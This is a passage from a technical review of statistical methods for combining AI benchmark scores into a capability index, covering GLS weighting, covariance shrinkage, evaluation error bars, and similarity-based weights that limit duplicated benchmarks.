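Altonji and Segal found the same problem in a more general setting in *Small-Sample Bias in GMM Estimation of Covariance Structures* (1996). They fitted models of how earnings and hours of work vary together over time, and compared an estimated optimal weighting matrix with equal weights (the identity matrix). In small samples, the optimal matrix biased the estimates, nearly always towards zero, because its errors were correlated with the errors in the data it weighted. It also usually gave a larger mean squared error than equal weights. They then estimated the weighting matrix from one part of the sample and fitted the models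 to the other. This removed the bias, but equal weights still usually did better.

Smith and Wallis (2009) support diagonal weights as well as equal ones. They concluded that a forecaster who estimates weights should ignore the covariances and weight each forecast by the inverse of its mean squared error. Claeskens and colleagues agree that estimating the covariances makes the weights more variable. An evaluator with 38 benchmarks would have to estimate 38 variances for a diagonal matrix and another 703 covariances for a full one.

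Simple averaging doesn't always beat estimated weights. Elliott and Liao compared the two on all 6,648 sets of three forecasters in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters who had predicted real GDP in more than 40 of the same periods. On new data, the simple average did better in about half of the sets. The forecasters' errors had similar variances and were all positively correlated, and both conditions favour averaging.

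Differences between sets of weights are also hard to detect. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, simulated two forecasts whose best weights were 0.25 and 0.75. With fewer than 1,000 observations, a standard test of forecast accuracy detected the disadvantage of equal weights less than half the time. When other weights fail to beat equal weights, the test may therefore have too little power to detect their advantage. Frazier and colleagues also find that the puzzle disappears when forecasters estimate the weights and the underlying forecasting models together, instead of fitting the models first.

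Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, make an objection that applies more directly to benchmarks. Researchers usually screen out poor and redundant forecasts before combining the rest, and adding a redundant forecast can make the plain average much worse. Leaderboards often contain near-duplicates, so the good record of averaging in economics may overstate how well it works on them.

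### What it costs to estimate Σ

Treating the weights as regression coefficients shows how much data they need. Start with the first benchmark's error and subtract multiples of the gaps between it and the other errors:

e₁ − β₂(e₁ − e₂) − … − β_p(e₁ − e_p)

The implied weights sum to one whatever the coefficients are. Choosing the p − 1 coefficients to minimise the variance is a least-squares regression. If the evaluator fits this regression to n independent, normally distributed observations of the errors, whose means are known to be zero, the expected variance on new data is (n − 1)/(n − p) times the minimum, or about 1/(1 − p/n) when p and n are both large.

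Estimating Σ also makes the error bars too small. The variance calculated from the estimated Σ is on average about 1 − p/n times the true minimum, because the regression has partly fitted noise.

| Observations per benchmark (n/p) | Actual variance ÷ minimum | Calculated variance ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 1.09 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0.98 |

With two observations per benchmark, the actual variance is four times the calculated one, so the error bars are half as long as they should be.

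In the example where GLS with a known Σ reduced the variance by 8.7%, a 9.5% inflation in variance cancels the gain. GLS breaks even under the approximate formula when n is 11.6 times p, or about twelve observations per benchmark. The exact formula requires fewer observations per benchmark for small sets, with a break-even point of 24 observations for the three benchmarks in the example and about 430 for 38 benchmarks with the same potential gain.

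Estimating the weights is more worthwhile when duplication is uneven. With ten near-duplicates and one independent benchmark, GLS reduces the variance from 0.76 under equal weights to 0.48, and 28 observations are enough for estimated weights to do as well as equal ones. Investors face the same trade-off with minimum-variance portfolios, and some compromise by moving the estimated weights part of the way towards equal ones. Bodnar, Parolya and Thorsén (2021) analyse two such methods in *Is the empirical out-of-sample variance an informative risk measure*.

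These figures are optimistic because evaluators cannot observe the errors, and residuals from an equal-weight fit are a poor substitute. On a complete table, each model's residuals sum to zero, so every row of the residual covariance matrix also sums to zero and the matrix has no inverse.

Using the score covariance can avoid this problem. Elliott and Liao point out that a shock common to all forecasts adds the same amount to every entry of the covariance matrix and leaves the optimal weights unchanged. In the additive model, capability is such a shock, so the score covariance and Σ give the same weights if capability is uncorrelated with the errors. They give different weights if capability affects some benchmarks more strongly than others. But even when the optimal weights are the same, the noise in the estimated weights depends on the variance of capability as well as that of the errors.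 If capability has twice the standard deviation of the errors, scores on benchmarks with independent errors correlate at 0.8, and the break-even point for the three benchmarks rises from 24 models to about 197, all of which must be independent.

Some leaderboards have enough models to estimate the covariance matrix. Sha and Zhao had thousands of models and only six benchmarks, so estimating the matrix would add very little error if the models were independent, though many of them share a base model. By contrast, Zeng and Papailiopoulos's score matrix has fewer models than benchmarks, so the sample covariance matrix would have no inverse even if no scores were missing.

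Zhu (2026) ran into these limits in *The Price of Intelligence*, which builds a capability-adjusted price index for AI services. The scores cover 782 models and 64 benchmarks, but only 3,796 of the 50,048 possible model-benchmark pairs, or 7.6%. Zhu wanted to examine the correlations between residuals for signs of a second dimension of capability, but the matrix was too sparse to factor.

These data were too sparse to estimate even a diagonal matrix reliably. When Zhu gave each benchmark its own error variance, the variance estimates for benchmarks with few scores fell towards zero. The benchmark with the fewest scores had five, and a curve could pass almost exactly through so few points. A benchmark with no apparent error would receive unlimited weight, so Zhu used one error variance for all 64.

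### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is a prominent index that leaves out correlations between errors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

1 / (1 + exp(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

This is a logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1. C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the slope. The expected score is 50% when capability equals difficulty. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, so a model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

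The 2025 version, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted this curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It used least squares and weighted every squared residual equally, so W was the identity matrix, and it added a small penalty on large parameter values. The error bars showed how far a single capability could move before the fit became 5% worse, and did not allow for correlated errors.

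Even with equal weights on residuals, steeper benchmarks have more influence on the capability estimate. Near the middle of the curve, one ECI point changes the expected score by a quarter of the slope, so a score on a steep benchmark gives a more precise estimate of capability. A benchmark's influence is proportional to the square of its slope. For a model with a capability of 145.4 and scores on only WeirdML and ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI would have 87% of the influence if both benchmarks were equally noisy.

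The present version is Bayesian and combines the scores with prior distributions to give a range of plausible values for each capability. Each benchmark has its own noise level, σ_b, which is the standard deviation of a score when the expected score is 50%. The standard deviation shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. Doubling a benchmark's noise level cuts its influence to about a quarter. The prior on the noise levels pulls them towards a common value and prevents the collapse to zero that Zhu encountered. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and reports a 90% interval for every other model.

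The model has no term for correlation between errors. Given the capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels, it treats all scores as independent, so it counts two similar benchmarks as two separate pieces of evidence.

Suppose a model has scores on five equally informative benchmarks, each with a fifth of the influence. Someone then splits one of them into two entries. If the noise came entirely from the choice of items, each half would be noisier, and the two together would have about the same influence as the original. But if most of the error comes from something both halves share, such as a grader or leaked source material, each half is nearly as precise as the whole. Together the halves then get a third of the total influence, twice as much as any other benchmark. The interval also becomes about 9% narrower, even though the split added no new information.

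The noise levels could make this worse, because two similar entries pull the capability estimates towards themselves, which shrinks their residuals and makes them look less noisy. Splitting a benchmark has less effect when a model has many scores. With twelve equally informative benchmarks, splitting one raises its share from 8% to 15%. Repeated scores can have the same effect as a split. In Zhu's data, 357 model-benchmark pairs have more than one published score, and the fit treats each score as a separate observation.

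Someone who prefers simple weights can agree that the interval should account for correlated errors and still reject GLS. The index-maker could exclude near-duplicate benchmarks, keep the weights simple and include the correlations when calculating the interval.

### Putting correlation into the error bars

For a least-squares fit with any fixed weighting matrix W, the variance rule w′Σw generalises to

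Var(θ̂) = (X′WX)⁻¹ X′WΣWX (X′WX)⁻¹

Statisticians call this the sandwich formula. It uses Σ without inverting it, so a rough estimate of Σ does much less harm. If an evaluator could observe the errors of n independent models, and those errors were normally distributed, the estimate of the variance w′Σw would have a relative standard error of √(2/n), regardless of the number of benchmarks. With 24 models, that is 29% for the variance and about 14% for the length of the error bar.

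Most of the practical work so far concerns correlation within a single benchmark, where the individual questions supply plenty of data. It began with *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set that the evaluator could have used. If the n questions are independent, the standard error of the average score is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n.

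Many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage, or translate one problem into several languages. A model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong. Miller allows for this with clustered standard errors, where each cluster is a group of related questions. For every pair of different questions in the same cluster, Miller multiplies the two scores' deviations from the average. The squared clustered standard error is the ordinary squared standard error plus the sum of these products divided by n², where n is the total number of questions and each pair is counted in both orders.

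The correction can be large. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages. On results from Anthropic's models, accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34, the same as for about 1,030 independent questions. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points.

When two models answer the same questions, the gain in precision from correlated scores follows from the variance of the difference:

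Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

In a hypothetical example from Miller, two models score 65.5% and 63.0% on the same 5,000 mathematics questions, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. If the scores were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 1.0 points. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, the standard error falls to 0.7, and the 2.5-point lead is 3.6 standard errors instead of 2.5. Neither pairing nor clustering changes a model's score or rank.

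Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how much pairing helps across more than 100,000 pairs of models. Wang separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. On most benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two models was about the same as that of one model's score. This implies a correlation of about 0.5 between their question scores, since Var(A − B) equals Var(A) when the variances are equal and the correlation is 0.5.

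HumanEval, a coding benchmark, has only 164 questions. For models that solve about half of them, an unpaired comparison can detect a gap of 11 percentage points at the 5% level, and a paired one can detect a gap of 8. Averaging many answers to each question removes most of the prediction noise and lowers the detectable gap to between 2 and 4 points. Wang did not correct for clusters of related questions, so the error bars would be too short for a benchmark that has them, such as DROP.

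### Error bars for many models and for ranks

Paired comparisons are awkward to show on a leaderboard because each pair of models has its own standard error. Wang gives the example of two similar models that both differ greatly from a baseline. The difference between the similar models has a much smaller variance than the difference between either one and the baseline, so a single error bar per model can't convey both variances.

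*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's formulas to any number of models. It treats each score as the sum of an overall mean, a model effect, a random effect for the question and leftover noise. All models share the question effect, since a hard question is hard for all of them. With two models, the method gives the same result as Miller's paired test. When questions are clustered, the method adds a random effect for each cluster.

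This is a GLS model, but it does not change the ranking. The shared question effect gives every pair of models the same covariance, so when all models answer all questions, GLS returns their plain average scores.

Testing many pairs also increases the chance of a false alarm. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. In 19% of the simulations, at least one pair appeared to differ. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%.

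Mandujano Reyes then compared six real models of about seven billion parameters on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro. The best scored 29.1% and the worst 23.8%. Paired tests found significant differences in five of the fifteen pairs, and only three survived the correction, although a leaderboard would still rank all six models from first to sixth. One of those three was borderline, with a p-value of 0.0034 in the random-effects model against a cutoff of 0.0033.

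Rank intervals show this uncertainty. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) builds them from paired tests, corrected for the number of tests. A model's best plausible rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better than it. Its worst plausible rank is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse than it. In a group of ten, a model with two significantly better models and five significantly worse ones could rank anywhere from third to fifth.

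Neuhof and Benjamini applied this to 15 models on MMLU, an exam benchmark, with 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated all 570,000 combinations as separate observations, the models were clearly distinguishable. When they averaged the scores within each subject and treated the 57 subjects as the sample, many intervals overlapped, and three models could plausibly have ranked fourth. The average scores were the same in both analyses. The first analysis supports conclusions only about these questions and prompts, while the second also allows for the possibility that another exam would cover other subjects.

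Neuhof and Benjamini leave the extension to several benchmarks for future work. An index would need it, because its error bars depend on correlations between benchmarks as well as between questions. In the earlier example, two models changed places when GLS weights replaced equal ones on the near-duplicates A and B and the independent benchmark C. If each error has a standard deviation of 3 points and the two models' errors are independent, the first model's lead of 0.3 points under equal weights has a standard error of 3.1, and its deficit of 1.4 points under GLS weights has a standard error of 3.0. Ignoring the correlation between A and B would reduce the equal-weights figure to 2.4. With either set of weights, an evaluator should report that the scores do not show which model is better, but a reader who looks only at the sorted list will see a different model on top depending on the weights.

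## The case for limiting redundancy without inverting an estimated covariance

An index-maker often knows that two benchmarks overlap but lacks the data to estimate how strongly their errors correlate. For example, two mathematics benchmarks may draw on the same competition, or one coding benchmark may be a revised edition of another. Equal weighting makes no use of this knowledge, and neither does GLS with a freely estimated Σ, where every covariance is estimated from the scores alone. A compromise is to build the known overlap into a formula with few unknowns.

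### Shrinking Σ towards a simple target

The mildest change keeps GLS but alters the matrix that goes into it. Ledoit and Wolf (2003), in *Honey, I Shrunk the Sample Covariance Matrix*, recommend this to investors, who use estimated covariances to choose among hundreds of shares. The most extreme entries of a sample covariance matrix tend to contain the most estimation error, and an optimiser relies most heavily on exactly those entries. Ledoit and Wolf therefore replace the sample matrix S with

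Σ̂ = δF + (1 − δ)S

where F is a target matrix with few free parameters and δ is a number between 0 and 1. S is right on average but noisy. F is stable but probably wrong. A mixture can be closer to the truth than either.

The target determines which simple weights the method approaches as δ rises. *Covariance Estimation* (2012) describes shrinking towards a multiple of the identity matrix, which leads to equal weights. *Beyond De Prado and Cotton* (2026) keeps the variances and shrinks only the covariances towards zero, because the covariances are the main source of noise. This leads to inverse-variance weights. The 2003 paper keeps the variances and shrinks every correlation towards the average correlation.

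The best δ balances the noise in S against the error in F. Let V be the total sampling variance of the entries that shrinkage changes, and D the squared distance between their target values and their true values. For a fixed target, the expected squared error of the mixture is δ²D + (1 − δ)²V, which is smallest at

δ = V / (V + D)

The earlier benchmarks A, B and C have unit variances and a correlation of 0.9 between A and B, and the target for all covariances is zero. If the errors are normally distributed with known means, the sample covariance of a pair has variance (1 + ρ²)/n. With each pair counted once, V is 3.81/n and D is 0.81. The best δ is 0.16 with 24 independent models and 0.48 with five. In practice V and D are unknown too, and Ledoit and Wolf give a formula for estimating the best δ from the data. This δ minimises the error in the matrix, which is not quite the same as minimising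 the error in the combined score.

Lau's correction for possible bias is a form of shrinkage. Multiplying a covariance matrix by a constant doesn't change the weights, so adding B² to each diagonal entry gives the same weights as mixing in some of the identity matrix. For A, B and C, setting the bias term B to 1 corresponds to a δ of one half, which lowers the correlation of 0.9 to 0.45 and gives the same weights of 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42.

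Shrinkage can also remove negative weights. With standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.8, shrinking the covariance towards zero removes the negative weight once δ reaches 0.375. Shrinking towards the average correlation would change nothing, because two benchmarks have only one correlation, which is its own average. Ledoit and Wolf also cite a proof by Jagannathan and Ma that forbidding negative weights in a portfolio acts as a kind of shrinkage. This gives index-makers a statistical reason for a rule they usually adopt for other reasons.

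Ledoit and Wolf tested shrinkage on shares. In each of 239 months, they formed portfolios from 30 to 500 shares, estimating the covariances from the previous 60 monthly returns. For every number of shares, excess returns varied less with shrinkage than with the sample matrix, and the portfolios changed less from month to month. Ledoit and Wolf (2004) explain that the gain is largest in such conditions, where the number of variables is comparable to the number of observations. The shrunk matrix is then substantially more accurate than the sample matrix, and its inverse is much less sensitive to small errors.

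Shrinkage has worked poorly on AI benchmarks. *Balance of Benchmarks* compiled a table of 5,371 scores published by model developers, covering 354 model configurations (a model with particular settings) and 148 benchmarks. Only 10.3% of the table's cells contain a score. The study shrank the covariance matrix of the scores, used its inverse to weight the benchmarks, and compared the resulting ranking with the rankings on benchmarks left out of the fit. The average rank correlation was 0.423, against 0.802 for the study's own method. On a fuller table from Artificial Analysis, with 14 benchmarks and 64% of cells filled, similar covariance weights reached 0.697 and a plain average of standardised scores reached 0.878.

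This is weak evidence against shrinkage itself. The study rescaled one fixed set of weights to cover the scores each model had, whereas GLS would invert a different part of the matrix for each pattern of missing scores. The study also used the score covariance, which gives the same weights as Σ only under conditions that real benchmarks may not meet.

Shrinking the residual covariance towards the identity matrix doesn't help either. This makes it invertible, but the rows of the residual covariance all sum to zero, so the rows of the shrunk matrix all have the same sum, and the weights are exactly equal whatever the data.

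### Building Σ from a few group terms

In *Nonlinear Shrinkage Estimation of Large-Dimensional Covariance Matrices*, Ledoit and Wolf call shrinkage arguably the most successful approach to estimating a covariance matrix when nothing more is known about its structure. Index-makers usually know more, because they can sort benchmarks into groups, such as coding or long documents, and assume that errors are correlated within groups but not between them.

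Suppose that a model's error on a benchmark is the sum of a part shared by the whole group, with variance τ², and a part specific to the benchmark, with variance σ². Every pair of benchmarks in a group then has an error correlation of ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²). If all the benchmarks have the same variance, GLS spreads weight evenly within each group and gives a group of n benchmarks a total weight proportional to

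n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A group's total weight is n when ρ is 0, so every benchmark counts equally, and 1 when ρ is 1, so every group counts equally. The two averages in *MMTEB* are these two extremes. A correlation of 0.5 would give the thirteen Indic classification tasks together 1.86 times the weight of the single clustering task.

The matrix now depends on one unknown correlation, and a rough guess is good enough. Suppose an index-maker puts A and B in one group and guesses that ρ is 0.5. If the true value is 0.9, the combined variance is 0.494, close to the minimum of 0.487 and well below the 0.533 of equal weights. If the errors are independent, the variance is 0.347, which is 4% higher than the minimum of 0.333. Guessing 1, which amounts to averaging over groups, would put it 12.5% above that minimum.

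Commercial risk models for shares have a similar structure. Ledoit and Wolf describe models with about 50 shared factors, including one for each industry, and remark that choosing the factors "is as much an art as it is a science". Choosing groups of benchmarks is no easier. A benchmark that asks models to write programs for physics problems could go under coding or science, and moving it between them changes many weights. Groups also give only partial protection against copies. If a group of five benchmarks has a fixed total weight and someone adds four copies of one of them, the share of the group held by that benchmark and its copies rises from one fifth to five ninths.

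### Weights that copies have to share

*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) uses distances between benchmarks instead of groups. The designer of an index chooses how to measure distance, and a formula turns the distances into weights. Berriaud and Wattenhofer argue that the formula should give every benchmark some weight, and give the same weight to benchmarks in symmetrical positions. Near-copies should get nearly equal weights, and a small change to a benchmark should change the weights only slightly. Adding a near-copy should affect the weights of only the benchmarks close to it.

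Their construction draws a ball of radius r around each benchmark. Where balls overlap, the shared volume is split equally among the benchmarks whose balls cover it, and a benchmark's weight is its share of the total volume covered. For instance, place three benchmarks on a line at 0, 0.1 and 5, with a radius of 1, so that volume is just length. The first two balls overlap along a length of 1.9, and each covers a further 0.1 alone. The first two benchmarks therefore get 1.05 each and the third gets 2, which gives weights of 0.256, 0.256 and 0.488. These are almost exactly the GLS weights for A, B and C, although the calculation uses no covariance.

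Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that giving a set of near-copies exactly the same total weight as a single original conflicts with treating near-copies alike. Suppose three similar benchmarks are all far from a fourth and together have half the weight. If the three are equally far from each other, symmetry gives each a sixth. If two are much closer to each other than to the third, those two count almost as one, so they get an eighth each and the third gets a quarter. As all three move closer together, the two arrangements become indistinguishable, but the weights stay different. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore drop the requirement of an exact total and require only that distant benchmarks keep their weights.

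The election can violate symmetry for non-Euclidean distances. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, remove this restriction with a method that needs only a table of distances. For a given radius, they link all pairs of items closer than that radius and put items with exactly the same neighbours into one class. Each class gets the same weight, split equally among its members. The final weights are averaged over many radii. Their main application is social media, where someone can post thousands of variations on one message, but the same thing could happen on a leaderboard. In an equal-weight index of ten benchmarks, adding ten near-copies of one benchmark raises its share from 10% to 55%. Under their rule, the gain has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of copies.

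### How *Balance of Benchmarks* sets its weights

*Balance of Benchmarks* combines a weighting of this kind with response curves like those of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The expected score of a model with ability θ on benchmark i is Φ(a_i(θ − b_i)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, b_i is the difficulty and a_i is the steepness. The study fits the curves to the scores, then estimates each model's ability by minimising the weighted sum of its squared residuals, and repeats the two steps six times. From the second round on, scores more than three standard deviations from their curve get less weight in the next fit.

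The benchmark weights come from written descriptions. The study passes each description through a text-embedding model and measures the angle d between every pair of the resulting lists of numbers. The similarity of two benchmarks is

k = exp(−d² / 2h²)

where the bandwidth h is a quarter of the median distance. A benchmark's weight is the reciprocal of its summed similarities, including its similarity of 1 to itself. An isolated benchmark has a weight of 1, two identical ones have a weight of one half each, and two with a similarity of 0.5 have a weight of 0.67 each.

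This bandwidth is so narrow that two benchmarks at the median distance have a similarity of about 0.0003, and only eight of the 10,878 pairs reach 0.5. The 148 benchmarks together count as about 104. RULER, which tests how well models handle long documents, appears six times with different document lengths, and the six entries together get 2.6 times the weight of an average benchmark.

The results depend heavily on the bandwidth h. On the Artificial Analysis data, the 14 benchmarks count as 12.5 at the chosen setting, but as only 1.5 if h equals the median distance. Widening the bandwidth strengthens the correction only up to a point, because once every benchmark counts as a near-copy of every other, the summed similarities are almost the same and the weights become nearly equal again.

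### Listing a benchmark five times

To test the weights, the study took eight benchmarks one at a time, added four exact copies of each and refitted the ranking. With equal weights, models moved an average of 1.95 places. With the reciprocal weights they moved 0.63 places, or 0.96 if each copy had a reworded description. The largest shift for a single model was still 44 places, compared with 73 under equal weights.

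Some movement remains because copies also reduce the weights of similar benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks have a similarity of 0.5 and four copies of the first are added. The combined weight of the first and its copies rises from 0.67 to 0.91, while the weight of the second falls from 0.67 to 0.29. The first benchmark's share of the pair's weight rises from 50% to 76%, not far below the 83% it would have with equal weights. GLS with the correct correlations would keep it at 50%. When the study labelled the copies from the start and split the original weight among them, no model moved.

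Exact copies with complete scores are the easiest case. On real leaderboards, different models report different benchmarks, so the study also gave the copies to only some of the models that had the original score. The table shows the average number of places that models moved. The per-model weights are the study's revision to handle missing scores, and the last column shows results for the rule of Berriaud and colleagues.

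| Models with the original score that also have the copies | Equal weights | Reciprocal weights | Per-model reciprocal weights | Class-based weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.95 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 75% | 1.61 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 1.20 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

At 25%, the reciprocal weights do worse than equal weights. Each of five identical entries has a weight of one fifth, so the benchmark gets its full weight of 1 for a model with all five scores, but only one fifth for a model with just the original score. The correction lowers a benchmark's weight because of copies that most models never took. Missing scores like these are common in the study's data, where only 36% of the models with a score on a typical benchmark also have one on the benchmark with the most similar description.

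No fixed set of positive benchmark weights can stop a benchmark from counting for more when it is copied. Suppose two models have the same scores, except that one also has a score on a copy of one benchmark. For that benchmark to have the same share in both models' totals, the original's weight alone must equal the combined weight of the original and the copy, so the copy's weight would have to be zero.

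The per-model weights use similarities summed only over the benchmarks for which a model has scores. If a model has only the original score, that score gets a weight of 1, and if it has all five, each gets a weight of one fifth. Average movement was lower than under equal weights in all 88 versions of the test. W is still diagonal, but its entries depend on which scores are missing, as they must for a diagonal matrix to match GLS on an incomplete table.

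A more realistic test added scores from 13 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis had rerun with its own software. These scores differ from the developers' scores. Adding them raised the 13 benchmarks' share of the total weight from 33.8% to 44.1% under equal weights. With per-model weights, the share rose from 33.7% to 35.9% when both versions of each benchmark had the same description, and to 39.4% when the descriptions were written separately. How well the method limits redundancy therefore depends on how consistently benchmarks are described.

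The reciprocal weights barely affect how well the fitted ranking predicts results on other benchmarks. The study left whole families of related benchmarks out of the fit and compared the fitted ranking with the models' rankings on the omitted benchmarks. Among models with at least three scores from a set of ten well-known benchmarks, the rank correlation was 0.839 with reciprocal weights and 0.840 with equal weights. Among models with at least one score from that set, the correlations were 0.802 and 0.799. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero, so the measured benefit of reciprocal weights is in stability.

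Using more benchmarks made a larger difference. Going from the ten well-known benchmarks to the full set raised the correlation from 0.804 to 0.839 in the stricter group and from 0.765 to 0.802 in the looser one. This supports limiting the joint weight of related benchmarks rather than deleting them. In the same study's simulation, adding four new independent measurements of one of eight capabilities, with the capability's weight held fixed, reduced the mean squared error by 10%, while adding four exact copies left it unchanged.

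### Where reciprocal weights and GLS part

Let Z be the matrix of similarities. The reciprocal rule weights each benchmark in proportion to one over its row sum in Z. GLS, with Z in place of Σ, weights each benchmark in proportion to its row sum in Z⁻¹. The two rules agree when similarity equals error correlation, the benchmarks have equal error variances, errors are correlated only within groups, and every pair in a group has the same correlation ρ. Each row for a group of n benchmarks then sums to 1 + (n − 1)ρ, and the reciprocal of that sum is the GLS weight derived above, before rescaling.

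The reciprocal rule and GLS disagree when overlap forms a chain. Suppose A and B have a correlation of 0.5, as do B and C, while A and C have none. The row sums are 1.5, 2 and 1.5, so the reciprocal rule gives weights of 0.364, 0.273 and 0.364, while GLS gives 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The reciprocal rule's weight for B reflects how much B resembles A and C, but does not reflect that A and C together supply everything useful in B. If the two correlations rise to 0.6, GLS gives B a weight of −0.33, as in the earlier example of a benchmark that combines material from two others, while the reciprocal rule's weights hardly change.

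The table shows the error variance of the combined score for several sets of weights, if every benchmark has an error variance of 1.

| Weights on A, B and C | True ρ = 0.4 | True ρ = 0.5 | True ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (0.333, 0.333, 0.333) | 0.511 | 0.556 | 0.600 |
| Reciprocal, assuming 0.5 (0.364, 0.273, 0.364) | 0.498 | 0.537 | 0.577 |
| GLS, assuming 0.5 (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
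| GLS, assuming 0.6 (0.667, −0.333, 0.667) | 0.644 | 0.556 | 0.467 |

The reciprocal rule improves on equal weights in every column, but only slightly. GLS with an assumed correlation of 0.6 does much better if that is the true correlation and much worse if the true correlation is 0.4. Dropping B is close to the best choice in every column. The class-based rule of Berriaud and colleagues gives equal weights here at every radius, because A, B and C either all have different neighbours or all have the same ones.

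Reciprocal weights can be seen as a first step towards GLS. The step starts from equal weights, divides each by the matching entry of Zw and rescales them to sum to one. Repeating it moves the chain's weights to 0.386, 0.228 and 0.386, and further steps bring them closer to 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The weights stop changing only when every benchmark that still has weight has the same entry in Zw, which is the minimum-variance condition. Stopping after one step loses some precision but keeps every weight positive.

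*Spread* (Willerton, 2012) compares the two formulas as measures of how many distinct points a set contains. The "spread" is the sum of the reciprocals, and the "magnitude" is the sum of all entries in the inverse of Z. Magnitude has the same form as Cadahia Delgado's effective number of independent units. The two measures are equal when all points are in equivalent positions. Magnitude is never smaller than spread if Z is positive definite, as a covariance matrix without exact duplicates is. In the chain, the spread is 1.83 and the magnitude is 2.

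Willerton also gives an example in which the inverse produces a negative weight: a star with one central point and at least four outer ones. The centre's weight is negative because the outer points already cover it. A broad exam that overlaps with many specialised benchmarks could get a negative weight for the same reason. Two formulas can also give nearly the same total but different individual weights. *Diversity Enhancement via Magnitude* (2022) recommends the spread as an approximation to magnitude that takes less computation, but reports that the individual reciprocals did not work as a replacement for the inverse-based weights in an optimisation procedure.

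### Similar descriptions and correlated errors

All of this assumes that benchmarks with similar descriptions have correlated errors, but their errors can be independent. If A and B had independent errors and a description similarity of 0.9, the reciprocal rule would still give them 0.256 each and C 0.487. The variance would be 0.369, or 11% more than with equal weights. When the error correlation is 0.9, the same weights reduce the variance by 8.7%. An index-maker who is unsure which case applies has little precision to gain from this rule.

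The most direct evidence is discouraging. *Balance of Benchmarks* examined 8,099 pairs of tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, using scores from 30 model configurations. After removing general ability, it found an association of 0.014 (95% interval −0.028 to 0.061) between the similarity of two tasks' descriptions and the correlation of their residuals. However, the models came from only three older families, so the residual correlations rest on few independent observations.

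Another result from the study, however, suggests that benchmarks with similar descriptions share something beyond general ability. On the Artificial Analysis data, the study predicted each model's rank on a withheld benchmark from its general ability and its residuals on similarly described benchmarks. After allowing for each model's general level, the predicted and actual ranks correlated at 0.48. When the study shuffled the descriptions among the benchmarks 200 times, the correlation averaged 0.36 and never exceeded 0.45. Either shared strengths or shared errors would produce this pattern.

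Defenders of similarity weights can reply that the weights are meant to control influence. An exact copy repeats the original's error regardless of how it is described, and the narrow bandwidth confines most of the correction to near-copies. For benchmarks that are merely related, someone still has to decide how much of an index should go to, say, long documents, and the number of RULER variants that exist is a poor basis for that decision. This defence is reasonable, but anyone who makes it gives up the claim that the weights make the score more precise.

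Descriptions can also miss overlap that does affect errors. Two of the Artificial Analysis benchmarks, τ²-Bench and τ-Bench Banking, both have models use tools while talking to a simulated user, so a flaw in the simulation could affect both. Their descriptions differ enough that the formula gives them a similarity of only about 0.08. Climate scientists have the same problem when they average simulations. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* that research groups share literature, ways of representing physical processes and evaluation data, so their models are not independent estimates.

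Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the choice of distance to the designer, who could base it on benchmarks' documented origins instead of their descriptions. *Balance of Benchmarks* tried a simple version, in which all benchmarks derived from the same source share one unit of weight. With these weights, adding four copies moved models by 1.01 places on average, which was worse than with description-based weights (0.63) but better than with equal weights (1.95). In the stricter group of models, the rank correlation with held-out benchmarks was 0.852, compared with 0.839 for description-based weights, but the difference was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

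## How much error benchmarks share through common and related items

An evaluator who has the item lists of two benchmarks can count the items they share and calculate how much correlation those items cause, which isn't possible from the benchmarks' written descriptions and documented origins alone. The size of the correlation largely determines how much GLS can improve on diagonal weights.

### Benchmarks that share items

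Suppose benchmark A has n_A items, benchmark B has n_B, and n_s items appear in both. Suppose also, as in Miller's error bars, that the items are a random sample from a much larger set. A model's score on each item then differs from its average on that larger set by an independent amount with variance v. The benchmark score is an average of item scores, so its sampling error has variance v/n_A on A and v/n_B on B.

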